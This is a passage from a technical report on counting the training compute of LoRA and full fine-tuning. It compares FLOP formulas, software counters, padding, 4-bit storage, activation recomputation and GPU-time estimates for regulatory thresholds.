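An adapter-only count gives roughly the right total if the frozen weights do not run during training. CASAL's last stage meets this condition because both passes stay inside a one-layer network, so Yang and colleagues can reasonably use 6 × N_trainable for their own method. More generally, a developer can run a frozen model once, store its activations and train a small module on them, but then has to add the compute for that run separately. An ordinary LoRA job cannot reuse stored activations this way because each adapter update changes the activations in all the layers above it.

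Wondrasek multiplies trainable parameters by tokens and by 2, and says the 2 covers the forward and backward passes, but it covers only the forward pass. The result for the reference job is about 2,800 times too low. The formula is wrong for any ordinary training set-up, because even a single matrix trained on stored inputs takes 4 FLOP per weight: 2 to compute its output and 2 to compute the weight gradient.

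The guide's example is a LoRA job with 10 million adapter parameters and 100 billion tokens, for which Wondrasek calculates 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The calculation does not use the size of the base model. With a 7-billion-parameter base, the 4+2 formula gives:

(4 × 7.01 billion + 2 × 0.01 billion) × 100 billion = 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 1,400 times the published figure. For a base model with 175 billion parameters, the size in the guide's example of full fine-tuning, the total is 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or 35,000 times the published figure. Wondrasek compares the job with one third of GPT-4's estimated training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. All three totals are below that, so the example's conclusion holds, but the margin would be smaller if the original model had been trained with less compute.

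The full fine-tuning example also uses a factor of 2, which gives 1.75 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 5.25 × 10^22. Wondrasek states that methods such as LoRA typically use 0.1–1% of the FLOP of full fine-tuning. The guide's formula would give such figures for any adapter with 0.1–1% of the parameters, because it uses the same factor for both methods, so the ratio of their FLOP always equals the trainable share of the parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, avoids this by also counting frozen parameters, with an adjustable weight that would have to be two thirds to match the derived count.

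### Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning

The choice of formula can determine which method appears to use less compute. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on logic puzzles, increasing the number of steps it had to look ahead each time it reached 98% accuracy. With adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices, rank-8 LoRA took 0.95 times as much compute as full fine-tuning to master puzzles requiring up to 128 steps of lookahead, and rank-64 LoRA took 0.85 times as much.

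The next table shows these ratios recalculated with other formulas, using the published totals and adapter sizes of about 5 million parameters at rank 8 and 40 million at rank 64.

| FLOP per token for LoRA | Rank 8 ÷ full fine-tuning | Rank 64 ÷ full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × N_base + 6 × N_trainable (published) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 6 × N_total | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| 2 × N_base + 6 × N_trainable | 0.48 | 0.46 |
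| 6 × N_trainable | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The 6 × N_total formula gives LoRA a higher compute estimate than full fine-tuning at both ranks. Counting only trainable parameters gives rank 8 a far lower estimate than rank 64, although the rank 8 run used more compute.

The published ratios also leave out the attention term. The totals imply an average of about 1,500 tokens per puzzle, and the rank-8 run processed about 40% more tokens than full fine-tuning. Adding a rough attention term for texts of this length brings rank 8's compute level with full fine-tuning's, and rank 64's to about 0.9 times that amount. Each result comes from a single run, and the ratios depend on the stopping point. Rank 8 took 1.9 times as much compute as full fine-tuning to master puzzles of up to 32 steps.

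*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods on the same model, data and batch size, but not at equal compute. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, although LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA trained 3.1–12.6% of the parameters, so by the derived count it used about 70–80% of the compute. With the same compute as full fine-tuning, it could have processed roughly 25–40% more tokens. Under the 6ND rule, both methods would appear to use about the same compute, so LoRA would seem to perform worse at equal compute.

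*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) equalises total FLOP, including for a LoRA baseline, and converts compute into tokens using the number of active parameters, which can include frozen ones. If such a conversion counts 6 FLOP per token for every active parameter, a LoRA stage with a frozen base gets only about two thirds of the tokens that equal compute would allow.

In reinforcement learning, the formula also affects how training compute appears to be divided. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) separates the compute for generating answers, scoring them and updating the model, and includes computation through the frozen weights in LoRA updates. Suppose the reference model trains once on each token it generates, and scoring takes almost no compute. For each token, generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter and the LoRA update about 4, so updates account for 67%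 of the total. Counting only trainable parameters in the update would make its share appear to be 0.2%.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares GPU hours instead, counting one hour on an H200 as two on an H100. LoRA took fewer adjusted hours for two of the three model families and more for the third, where the selected LoRA run had a longer schedule. In one of the two families where LoRA took fewer hours, it reached only about half the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

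## Software that counts during training

Training software can count FLOP while a job runs. Some counters apply a formula like those in the previous section to the numbers of parameters and tokens. Others intercept each matrix multiplication as it runs, calculate its FLOP from the sizes of the two matrices, and add up the results. Neither kind measures activity on the chip. A counter that records multiplications leaves out the weight gradients of frozen weights because the training software never computes them. A formula gives the correct count for LoRA only if it accounts for frozen weights.

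### How the counters treat frozen weights

PyTorch, a software framework for building and training neural networks, has a tool called *FlopCounterMode* that records the operations run inside a marked block of code. *Add flop counter utility (#95751)*, the note on the change that introduced the tool, points out that the count includes the backward pass if the block does. For a frozen matrix in a LoRA job, PyTorch runs only two of the three multiplications, so the counter should record 4 FLOP per weight per token, which matches the derived count.

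A recorded count also reflects where the adapters sit. If a developer adapts only the top layer of the reference model, the counter records the shorter backward pass, whereas the 4+2 formula would give a total nearly three quarters too high.

The main risk with this design is an undercount. PyTorch needs a formula for each type of operation. An ordinary operation without one runs normally but adds zero to the total, unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have formulas. Developers often replace standard operations with faster custom code, particularly in attention, and they may have to register a formula for each replacement. For some special operations, the counter stops with an error by default. The skip_unsupported setting lets them run uncounted, with a warning and a list of what the counter missed.

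The same setting matters for custom GPU programs written in the Triton language. By default, the counter counts such a program's FLOP without running it, so the program's output is meaningless. A developer who wants to count FLOP during real training therefore has to change the setting if the model uses Triton code.

The profiler in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, records the operations of the forward pass and estimates the backward pass as twice that amount. This is right for full fine-tuning, but the profiler doesn't check which weights are frozen, so its total for LoRA is 50% too high, as with 6 × N_total × D.

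DeepSpeed uses this factor only to report speeds, such as the FLOP/s of the forward and backward passes together. For a LoRA job, those speeds are also about 50% too high. The function that returns total FLOP counts only the forward pass, so a developer who uses its result for a whole training step reports half the compute of LoRA and a third of the compute of full fine-tuning. According to its description, the function returns the number of multiply-accumulate operations, but for a linear layer it returns twice that number, which is the FLOP count. Anyone who follows the description and doubles the result to get FLOP will report twice the correct figure.

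LitGPT, an open-source library for training language models, offers both designs. Its estimator counts three passes for trainable parameters and two for frozen ones, at 2 FLOP per parameter per pass. This is the 4+2 formula, so it counts the frozen weights correctly.

The estimator overcounts attention, however. It calls the same function once for the trainable parameters and once for the frozen ones, and each call adds the attention arithmetic for the whole model. It then multiplies the first result by three and the second by two, so it counts attention five times instead of three. This happens even in full fine-tuning, where no parameters are frozen. The function also includes the masked half of the attention scores. With texts of 4,096 tokens, the estimator would give 1.99 × 10^19 FLOP for LoRA on the reference job, about a third more than the derived 1.50 × 10^19.

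LitGPT's estimator also treats every text as having the maximum length. According to a comment in the code, this is probably false in fine-tuning. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens and examples of 512 tokens, the count for the weights alone would be eight times the correct figure.

LitGPT's other function runs PyTorch's counter on one forward and one backward pass, and LitGPT's speed monitor then uses the result for every batch. This avoids the double counting but requires a representative batch. According to the code's comments, the estimator's results are about 10% higher than the recorded ones, partly because it includes embedding weights that aren't used in arithmetic.

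The transformer formula in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas*, part of its reinforcement learning library, uses a fixed multiplier of 3 × 2 × 2. One factor of 2 covers the multiplication and addition, the other covers pairs of similar matrices in the standard transformer, and the 3 matches the three jobs of a full training step. The formula adjusts attention for the causal mask and for heads that share values, but the multiplier doesn't change when weights are frozen. For LoRA, the formula therefore counts 6 FLOP per frozen weight instead of 4.

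Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used program for fine-tuning, returns a FLOP count called total_flos at the end of a run. The documentation of Kaira, a library that inherits Trainer's functions, describes the calculation as covering every forward and backward pass and does not mention frozen weights. One user who trained a new Llama model with 106 million parameters on 52 million tokens got a total_flos of 2.7 × 10^16, while the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^16. The lower figure matches 6 FLOP per token for about 87 million parameters, and the missing 20 million could be an embedding table.

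If total_flos applies the same factor of 6 to frozen weights, it would give 1.69 × 10^19 FLOP for LoRA on the reference job. This is 31% above the derived count rather than 50%, because total_flos also leaves out the embedding table, which cancels part of the error. A developer can test this by running the same few batches twice, once with the base model frozen and once with it unfrozen. If total_flos hardly changes, it counts frozen weights as trainable.

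The table compares the counters on the reference LoRA job. It leaves out attention arithmetic that involves no weights, so the figures show only how each counter treats parameters.

| Counter | Method | FLOP per frozen weight per token | LoRA on the reference job (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's FlopCounterMode | Records forward and backward passes | 4 | 1.29 × 10^19 |
| LitGPT's estimator | Formula | 4 | 1.29 × 10^19 |
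| DeepSpeed's profiler | Records forward pass and multiplies by 3 | 6 | 1.93 × 10^19 |
| NVIDIA's transformer formula | Formula | 6 | 1.93 × 10^19 |
| Hugging Face's total_flos | Formula | Not documented | 1.69 × 10^19 if the factor is 6 |

### Padding, embeddings and recomputation

Even counters that handle frozen weights correctly can give different token counts. GPUs process texts in rectangular batches, so the software usually adds padding tokens to shorter texts until they are as long as the longest one. Suppose a batch has one text of 2,000 tokens and seven of 400. It contains 4,800 real tokens, but the padded batch has 16,000 positions. Unless the software removes the padding first, the model performs the same multiplications for a padding token as for a real one.

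A counter based on matrix sizes, such as PyTorch's, includes this work. Whether a formula does depends on how the developer counts tokens. If the whole reference job had batches like the one above, a LoRA run on a billion real tokens would perform 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while the 4+2 formula applied to real tokens would give 1.29 × 10^19, the arithmetic that the real text required. Developers can avoid most of the difference by packing short texts together.

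A counter can also mistake real tokens for padding. The script in the Amazon Web Services tutorial *Scale LLM fine-tuning with Hugging Face and Amazon SageMaker AI* uses the end-of-text marker as its padding token, so a counter that finds padding by its token number would also skip the real end markers. It would miss only a few tokens per example, which matters little unless the examples are very short.

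Some formula-based counters subtract the embedding parameters because looking up an embedding requires no arithmetic. Training code from Meta, for example, totals them separately. For a model such as Llama-3.2-3B, which also uses the embedding table to compute its output, subtracting these parameters makes the count 12% too low. A counter that records multiplications avoids this error because it includes the output multiplication but not the lookup.

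Activation recomputation adds to a recorded count because the software runs parts of the forward pass again. With full recomputation, a recorder would count about 1.93 × 10^19 FLOP for LoRA on the reference job, while the 4+2 formula would still give 1.29 × 10^19. DeepSpeed has a separate recomputation factor, which is zero by default. Setting it to one makes the profiler count the backward pass as three times the forward pass, for a total of 2.57 × 10^19. This is a third more than the software performs, because the profiler still includes gradients for the frozen weights, which LoRA doesn't compute.

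### Weights stored in 4 bits

QLoRA's 4-bit storage can make software undercount the base model's parameters. Software usually counts the elements in each stored tensor, but 4-bit storage packs two weights into each one-byte element, so the count for those weights is half the true number. Users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Number of parameters reduced after loading in 4bit*, noticed that a model's linear layers seemed to have lost half their parameters.

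The undercount can be larger. The script in AWS's tutorial stores the packed weights in 16-bit elements, which hold four weights each. Counting the elements then gives only a quarter of the weights in the packed layers. The embedding table normally stays unpacked, so the error for the whole model is somewhat smaller.

| How the software stores Llama-3.2-3B's linear layers | Parameters found by a plain count, with adapters | 4+2 formula on the reference job (FLOP) | Share of the correct count |
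|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per element | 3.22 billion | 1.29 × 10^19 | 100% |
| Two 4-bit weights per byte | 1.81 billion | 0.72 × 10^19 | 56% |
| Four 4-bit weights per 16-bit element | 1.10 billion | 0.44 × 10^19 | 34% |

Some software corrects for packing by doubling the count for 4-bit layers. This works when weights are stored in one-byte elements, but gives only half the true count when they are stored in 16-bit elements. It is safer to take the parameter count from the unpacked model or its published specifications. Packing also distorts the trainable share, because it reduces the apparent size of the base model but not of the adapters. With two weights per byte, the reference job's trainable share appears as 0.13% instead of 0.07%.

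A recorder avoids the packing error if it intercepts each multiplication after QLoRA has converted the weights back to 16 bits, because it then uses the full matrix size. But if custom code converts and multiplies in a single operation, the recorder may count nothing unless it has a formula for that operation.

### AWS's Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter

In May 2026, AWS published the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, an open-source tool that counts training compute for the EU's rules on modified models. The tool, described in AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, works with Hugging Face's training software on AWS's servers. A developer turns it on with one line in a configuration file. After the training job, the meter writes a report of the compute used and compares the total with a legal threshold.

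The meter calculates its main figure with the 4+2 formula. It counts the model's total and trainable parameters at the start, adds up the non-padding tokens across all GPUs during training, and applies the formula at the end. AWS notes that this gives a lower and more accurate result for LoRA than the Commission's 6 × P × D. The meter also calculates an upper bound by multiplying the number of GPUs, the training time and the chip's peak speed, which assumes the chips ran at full speed throughout. AWS recommends the formula's result for compliance and offers the upper bound as a safety margin.

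This design is sound for an ordinary dense model with 16-bit weights and adapters in every layer, trained on short texts. It has no term for attention, so its result would be too low for long texts. It also counts every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, which would make the result far too high.

The code that AWS shows uses a plain element count, and the name of its example configuration file includes "qlora". Unless another part of the software corrects the count, the meter will also report too little compute for jobs with packed four-bit weights.

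AWS's example uses the same base model and adapter settings as the reference job, so AWS's published figures can be checked directly. AWS reports about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP for one million tokens with LoRA and 1.9 × 10^19 with full fine-tuning, but the meter's own formula gives much smaller totals.

| Count for Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA (FLOP) | Full fine-tuning (FLOP) | LoRA ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's figures for one million tokens | 6.7 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 0.35 |
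| 4+2 formula, one million tokens | 1.29 × 10^16 | 1.93 × 10^16 | 0.67 |
| 4+2 formula, one billion tokens | 1.29 × 10^19 | 1.93 × 10^19 | 0.67 |

AWS's figure for full fine-tuning is 1,000 times too high for a million tokens but correct for a billion, so the stated token count is probably a mistake. Even with a billion tokens, the LoRA figure is only about half what it should be. By AWS's two figures, LoRA saves nearly two thirds of the compute, but by the meter's formula it can save at most one third for a single model.

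AWS also prints a sample report from a small demonstration job, and its figures do not fit the stated settings either.

| Entry in the sample report | Published value | Value from the stated settings |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,585,294,704 | 3,215,043,584 |
| Trainable parameters | 680,094,720 | 2,293,760 |
| FLOP from the formula, for 2,150 tokens | 1.45 × 10^13 | 2.77 × 10^13 |

The published total is about half the model's real parameter count, and the published trainable count is nearly 300 times the number of parameters in the adapters. The sample's figures therefore imply that the job trained 43% of the model's parameters instead of 0.07%. Packing does not explain the total, which matches neither packed count given above for Llama-3.2-3B. The figures may belong to another model.

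The sample is also inconsistent with itself. Putting its own parameter and token counts into the 4+2 formula gives:

(4 × 1.585 billion + 2 × 0.680 billion) × 2,150 = 1.66 × 10^13 FLOP

The report gives 1.45 × 10^13, about 12% less. The 6ND rule would give 2.05 × 10^13 for the same inputs, so using that rule by mistake does not explain the difference.

The number of tokens the job processed is also unclear. The sample lists 2,150 tokens processed over ten epochs (passes through the dataset), but elsewhere AWS gives 2,150 as the size of the dataset. If the dataset has 2,150 tokens, the job processed 21,500, and the correct total is 2.77 × 10^14 FLOP, 19 times the published figure.

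The report's percentage entry, 0.000000439, is ten times too high. 1.45 × 10^13 FLOP is 0.0000000439% of the report's 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP threshold. Ten epochs could explain the difference, although AWS does not say how it calculated the entry.

The GPU-based bound also doesn't match its formula. The sample gives 1.52 × 10^15 FLOP for 245.3 seconds on one A10G, an NVIDIA GPU, which implies a peak speed of 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. LitGPT's table of chip speeds lists the A10G at 31.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic and 125 × 10^12 for 16-bit, so the bound should have been 5 to 20 times higher. The published value is still above the corrected count, even with 21,500 tokens, so it works as an upper bound for this job.

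None of these errors would change the job's legal classification. Even the largest corrected total for the demonstration job is less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold, and full fine-tuning on a billion tokens would reach about 0.06% of it. The errors are still a reason to check automatic reports, because a developer with a much larger job could rely on the same software. The meter's report lists the parameter and token counts behind its total, so a developer can compare them with the base model's published size, the adapter settings and the length of the dataset before filing the result.

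## Inferring the count from GPU time

An analyst who knows neither the size of a model nor its number of training tokens may still know which chips the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI's second method converts this into an estimate of compute:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed in the chip maker's specifications, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. NVIDIA's A100, for example, has a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Eight A100s running for a day at 40% utilisation perform 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

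The peak depends on the number format. The A100's specifications also list 19.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 × 10^12 for 16-bit matrices in which half the entries are zero. Epoch AI notes that the figure for these sparse matrices matters only when running a finished model. An analyst who picks the wrong row can be wrong by a factor of 2 or 16, even before accounting for utilisation.

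Utilisation is harder to find. Chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from other chips, and small tasks leave some of their arithmetic units idle. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models. The figures it collected range from 10%, an assumption for developers who make little effort to optimise, to 75% in its own tests of image-processing networks on single GPUs. The highest figure for large runs on many chips is 62%, with GSPMD, a system Google has used. The analyst also needs to know what the reported hours cover, because they may include evaluation, saving the model and failed attempts.

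### Two kinds of utilisation

Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the operations that the model needs for one forward and one backward pass. Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts every operation that the chips execute, including repeated ones. Chowdhery and colleagues introduced the distinction in a 2022 paper on PaLM, Google's language model. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), a study from NVIDIA, adopted it, and the study's timings show how much the two measures can differ.

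"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" reports training a model of GPT-3's size on 64 A100s. A training step took 18.13 seconds when the software repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, and 13.75 seconds when it repeated only a small part. The faster version reached 51.4% model utilisation and 52.8% hardware utilisation, and the timings imply about 39% and 52% for the slower one. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but a quarter of their work in the slower version was repetition, so multiplying its GPU time by hardware utilisation would overstate the compute the model needed by a third.

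A run's logged utilisation is usually a FLOP count divided by the running time and the peak speed. An analyst who puts it into the hardware formula therefore gets the original count back, including any errors. If the software counted 6 FLOP per frozen weight for a LoRA run, as DeepSpeed's profiler does, the logged utilisation and the estimate are both 50% too high. The hardware formula gives independent evidence only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as a similar run or a tool that reads the chip's activity counters.

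### Activation recomputation

In full activation recomputation, the software keeps only the inputs to each group of layers and runs the forward pass again just before the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) describes this as necessary for reasonably large models split by layers across GPUs. The second forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, whether or not the weights are frozen.

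| Method | Forward | Repeated forward | Activation gradient | Weight gradient | Total per parameter per token | Reference job (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.93 × 10^19 |
| Full fine-tuning, recomputation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.57 × 10^19 |
| LoRA | 2 | 0 | 2 | almost 0 | 4 | 1.29 × 10^19 |
| LoRA, recomputation | 2 | 2 | 2 | almost 0 | 6 | 1.93 × 10^19 |

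With recomputation, LoRA executes a quarter fewer operations than full fine-tuning, instead of a third fewer. Hardware utilisation is then 1.33 times model utilisation for full fine-tuning and 1.5 times for LoRA, so the conversion factor for ordinary training is wrong for LoRA.

The total in the last row matches 6ND only because the repeated forward pass happens to take as much compute as the missing weight gradients would have. A developer who records 1.93 × 10^19 FLOP for the reference LoRA job can check for recomputation by timing or recording a few batches with it turned off. The distinction also matters legally because the European Commission excludes recomputed operations from its count.

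Recomputation doesn't always add this much. Korthikanti and colleagues repeated only the attention steps that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this saved 70% of the activation memory and added 2.7% to the FLOP count. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of recomputation a developer used.

Even here, time was not exactly proportional to arithmetic. On one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation increased the combined time of the forward and backward passes by 39%, whereas the FLOP count predicts 33%. Without recomputation, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass took 11.9, about one and a half times as long, although it does twice the arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues explain that their software sends data between GPUs while it computes weight gradients, which hides some communication time in the backward pass but not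 in the forward pass.

### Measured speeds

If speed depended only on the number of arithmetic operations, low-rank LoRA would process 1.5 times as many tokens per second as full fine-tuning. In the measurements below, LoRA's speed ranges from about two thirds to 1.43 times that of full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues report a 25% speedup from LoRA on GPT-3, meaning that training took 25% less time per token and throughput rose by 33%. If full fine-tuning takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and LoRA takes 4, each GPU sustained 34 × 10^12 FLOP/s with full fine-tuning and 30 × 10^12 with LoRA, so LoRA used the GPUs about 12% less efficiently. But if both runs used full recomputation, the counts are 8 and 6, and each GPU sustained about 45 × 10^12 FLOP/s with either method. At equal efficiency, LoRA's lower count would raise throughput by 33%, almost exactly the gain they measured. Recomputation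 is plausible for a model this large, but the speeds are also consistent with no recomputation and less efficient GPU use under LoRA.

Results on newer GPUs differ even in which method is faster. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025), a paper on robot-control models, reports training speeds on eight H100s. Its new model, Oat-VLA, trained at 268.7 samples per second with full fine-tuning and 353.3 with LoRA at the same batch size, a gain of 31%. At the largest batch tested for each method, the gain fell to 20%. For OpenVLA, the comparison model, LoRA was 43% faster than full fine-tuning, with a batch half as large. The two methods also divided the work among the GPUs differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

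In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which also used eight H100s, LoRA on all linear layers reduced throughput by about 15% at a given batch size. Higher ranks were slower still, especially rank 512. These runs used Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used LoRA library, without further optimisation, so better code might narrow the gap.

Ko timed the forward and backward passes of three small models on one A100, with four texts per batch. LoRA was slower for all three. With 1,024-token texts, the two passes on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-xl took 437 milliseconds with LoRA and 343 with full fine-tuning. About three quarters of the difference came from the forward pass, where LoRA can only add work. On the 345-million-parameter GPT2-medium with 512-token texts, LoRA took 47% longer than full fine-tuning.

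The last column of the table shows how efficiently LoRA used the chips compared with full fine-tuning, assuming that LoRA needs two thirds of the arithmetic and that neither run repeats any.

| Measurement | Hardware | LoRA speed ÷ full fine-tuning | LoRA utilisation ÷ full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | Any | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| *Focusing on What Matters*, OpenVLA, smaller batch for LoRA | 8 H100s | 1.43 | 0.95 |
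| Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 | V100s | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| *Focusing on What Matters*, Oat-VLA, equal batches | 8 H100s | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* | 8 H100s | About 0.85 | About 0.57 |
| Ko, GPT2-xl, 1,024 tokens | 1 A100 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Ko, GPT2-medium, 512 tokens | 1 A100 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Much smaller networks give a result in between. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), a study of models that recognise human activities from sensor data, LoRA cut trainable parameters by more than 80% but training time by only about 10%.

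Differences in software settings make such comparisons harder to interpret. *torchtune* (2026), a paper on a PyTorch fine-tuning library, benchmarks full fine-tuning and LoRA on a single H100 so that connections between GPUs cannot slow either method. But the LoRA runs for one of the competing libraries use an 8-bit optimiser instead of the standard optimiser that is the benchmark's default. A difference in speed between the two methods for that library would partly reflect the optimiser.

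### Why time saved is not FLOP saved

A GPU can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory delivers them. A large matrix product uses each number many times once it has arrived, so arithmetic sets the pace. The adapter's products are different because one side of each matrix is only as long as the rank. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, give a formula for the operations per byte moved, which for 16-bit numbers is roughly:

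FLOP per byte = 1 ÷ (1/rank + 1/output width + 1/tokens)

With rank 16, an output width of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the LoRA matrix product performs about 16 FLOP per byte of memory traffic. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the product can reach only about 5% of peak speed.

Zhu and colleagues compared a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 layer with the same layer plus an adapter. The adapter reduced throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass, and raising the rank from 16 to 32 made little difference. At rank 16, the adapter added less than 1% to the forward pass's arithmetic but took 41% of its time. Most of that time was spent on simple steps that read and write large activations, such as scaling the adapter's output and adding it to the layer's. The adapter increased total memory traffic by a factor of 2.64.

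These figures show how LoRA can be slower than full fine-tuning. If one frozen multiplication takes one unit of time, the forward pass with an adapter takes about 1.7 units and the backward pass about 1.6, for a total of 3.2. Full fine-tuning needs three multiplications of the same size, or about 3 units. In a real run, full fine-tuning must also update every weight and, across several GPUs, exchange gradients for all of them, which helps explain why LoRA is still faster in some measurements.

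Each operation on a GPU also starts with a kernel launch, in which the main processor starts a small program on the GPU. The launch takes time no matter how little arithmetic follows, and adapters add several launches to every layer. *mLoRA* (2023), a paper on training many adapters at once, reports that combining the adapters' operations reduced launch time per training job but hardly changed the time spent executing them.

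In *PLoRA* (2025), packing several adapters into one QLoRA job on A10 GPUs raised throughput 4.72-fold over training one adapter with a batch size of 1. Packing doesn't reduce the arithmetic per token, and the packed job's utilisation could not exceed 100%, so the single job's utilisation was at most 21% if both set-ups used the same number of GPUs.

Larger batches have a similar effect. In *Focusing on What Matters*, raising the batch from 16 to 48 samples per GPU increased LoRA's speed from 307.2 to 384.0 samples per second, though the arithmetic per sample stayed the same. An analyst who assumed the same utilisation for both runs would conclude that the smaller-batch run used 25% more compute per sample.

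Reordering the same products can also reduce time far more than it reduces arithmetic. Cherniuk and colleagues chose the most efficient order for each layer and cut the time for a forward and backward pass by 11% to 28% compared with PEFT, mostly on a single A100. The largest gain was on the 350-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, where the time at rank 128 fell from 794 to 569 milliseconds. By their operation counts, the new order removes only about 7% of the arithmetic in that model's adapted layers. It adds BA to W before the forward pass, so the activations go through one large multiplication instead of three, and the software reads and writes them fewer times.

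Methods that train similar adapters can differ widely in chip utilisation. Zhang and colleagues compared the model utilisation of several methods on Llama2-7B at rank 64. Their own method, LoRA-FA, which freezes matrix A as well as the base weights, matched or slightly exceeded ordinary LoRA. All the other variants had lower utilisation, and Zhang and colleagues judged LoRA-Pro so inefficient that it was nearly unusable. Applying a utilisation figure measured for LoRA to a LoRA-Pro run would therefore greatly overstate its compute.

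Low-precision numbers introduce conversion work. Converting QLoRA's 4-bit weights back to 16 bits takes time, for example, although the matrix multiplications stay the same. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *FALQON*, measured this and two 8-bit methods on LLaMA-7B:

| Method | Seconds per training step | Compared with 16-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 16-bit | 2.87 | 1.00 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit storage | 5.45 | 1.90 |
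| LoRA, 8-bit with TorchAO | 2.18 | 0.76 |
| FALQON, 8-bit | 1.79 | 0.62 |

The GPU multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but TorchAO, a PyTorch library for low-precision arithmetic, cut the time by only 24%. Before each multiplication, the software must find the largest value in a matrix, scale the others to it and convert them. Choi and colleagues found that for the adapter's small matrices, these steps take more time than the faster multiplication saves. FALQON merges the adapter into the 8-bit base weights during training, which removes most of these conversions.

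The choice of GPU can reverse a comparison of two methods' GPU time, even though neither method's arithmetic changes. Choi and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train separate adapters for 6,040 users. On eight RTX 4090s, QLoRA would take 89 days and a variant called QA-LoRA would take 154. On eight H100s, QLoRA would be slower, taking 31 days to QA-LoRA's 25.

### What GPU time can and cannot establish

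Suppose a developer runs the reference LoRA job on one A100 without recomputation, and it takes 46 hours. The actual utilisation is 25%, but an analyst who knows only the chip and the hours has to assume a utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.17 × 10^19 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.58 × 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 30% (Epoch AI's default) | 1.55 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
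| 25% (actual) | 1.29 × 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.52 × 10^19 | 0.4 |

Assuming 50% utilisation doubles the count. The result is well outside the European Commission's 30% error margin and higher than the 1.93 × 10^19 FLOP for full fine-tuning, although the developer trained only 0.07% of the weights. Epoch AI's default happens to be accurate here, but it would be much less accurate for a job with an actual utilisation of 10%.

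The first row gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on utilisation. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, so the job took at most 5.17 × 10^19 FLOP, including any repeated work. The GPU-based bound in AWS's meter rests on the same principle. The bound holds only if the analyst includes all the chips and hours and uses the peak speed for the fastest number format in the run. For a job with 8-bit multiplications, the 16-bit peak could be too low.

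GPU time can also reveal large errors in a reported count. Counting only the trainable parameters gives 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP for this job, which would mean the A100 ran at 0.03% of its peak speed for 46 hours. Even badly optimised training rarely runs that slowly, so the formula is suspect. A reported count above 5.17 × 10^19 FLOP would be impossible, because the A100 could not do more than that in 46 hours at peak speed.

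The one-third difference in compute between LoRA and full fine-tuning is too small to detect from GPU time. A 46-hour run could be LoRA at 25% utilisation or full fine-tuning of the same model on the same tokens at 37%, and both utilisation values are ordinary. Timing both methods on the same machine does not solve the problem, because their utilisation differs. If utilisation were the same for both, Hu and colleagues' speeds would suggest that LoRA uses 25% less compute than full fine-tuning, while Ko's GPT2-xl timings would suggest that it uses 28% more. To tell the methods apart, an analyst has to find out which weights the developer froze.

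## Estimating from public documents

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training logs, so they estimate training compute from published figures. These may be parameter and token counts in a paper or model card, or GPU hours, which they combine with an assumed utilisation. To judge the size of a modification, they need separate estimates for the fine-tuning and the base model.

### Epoch AI's procedure

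Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 AI models, and the *Estimation* section of its documentation explains how it determines their training compute. If a developer reports the figure, Epoch AI uses it. If not, it counts operations from the model's size and data where it can, and otherwise uses chip time. It prefers counting because chip time usually requires a guess about utilisation, typically 30–50% for large runs on many chips.

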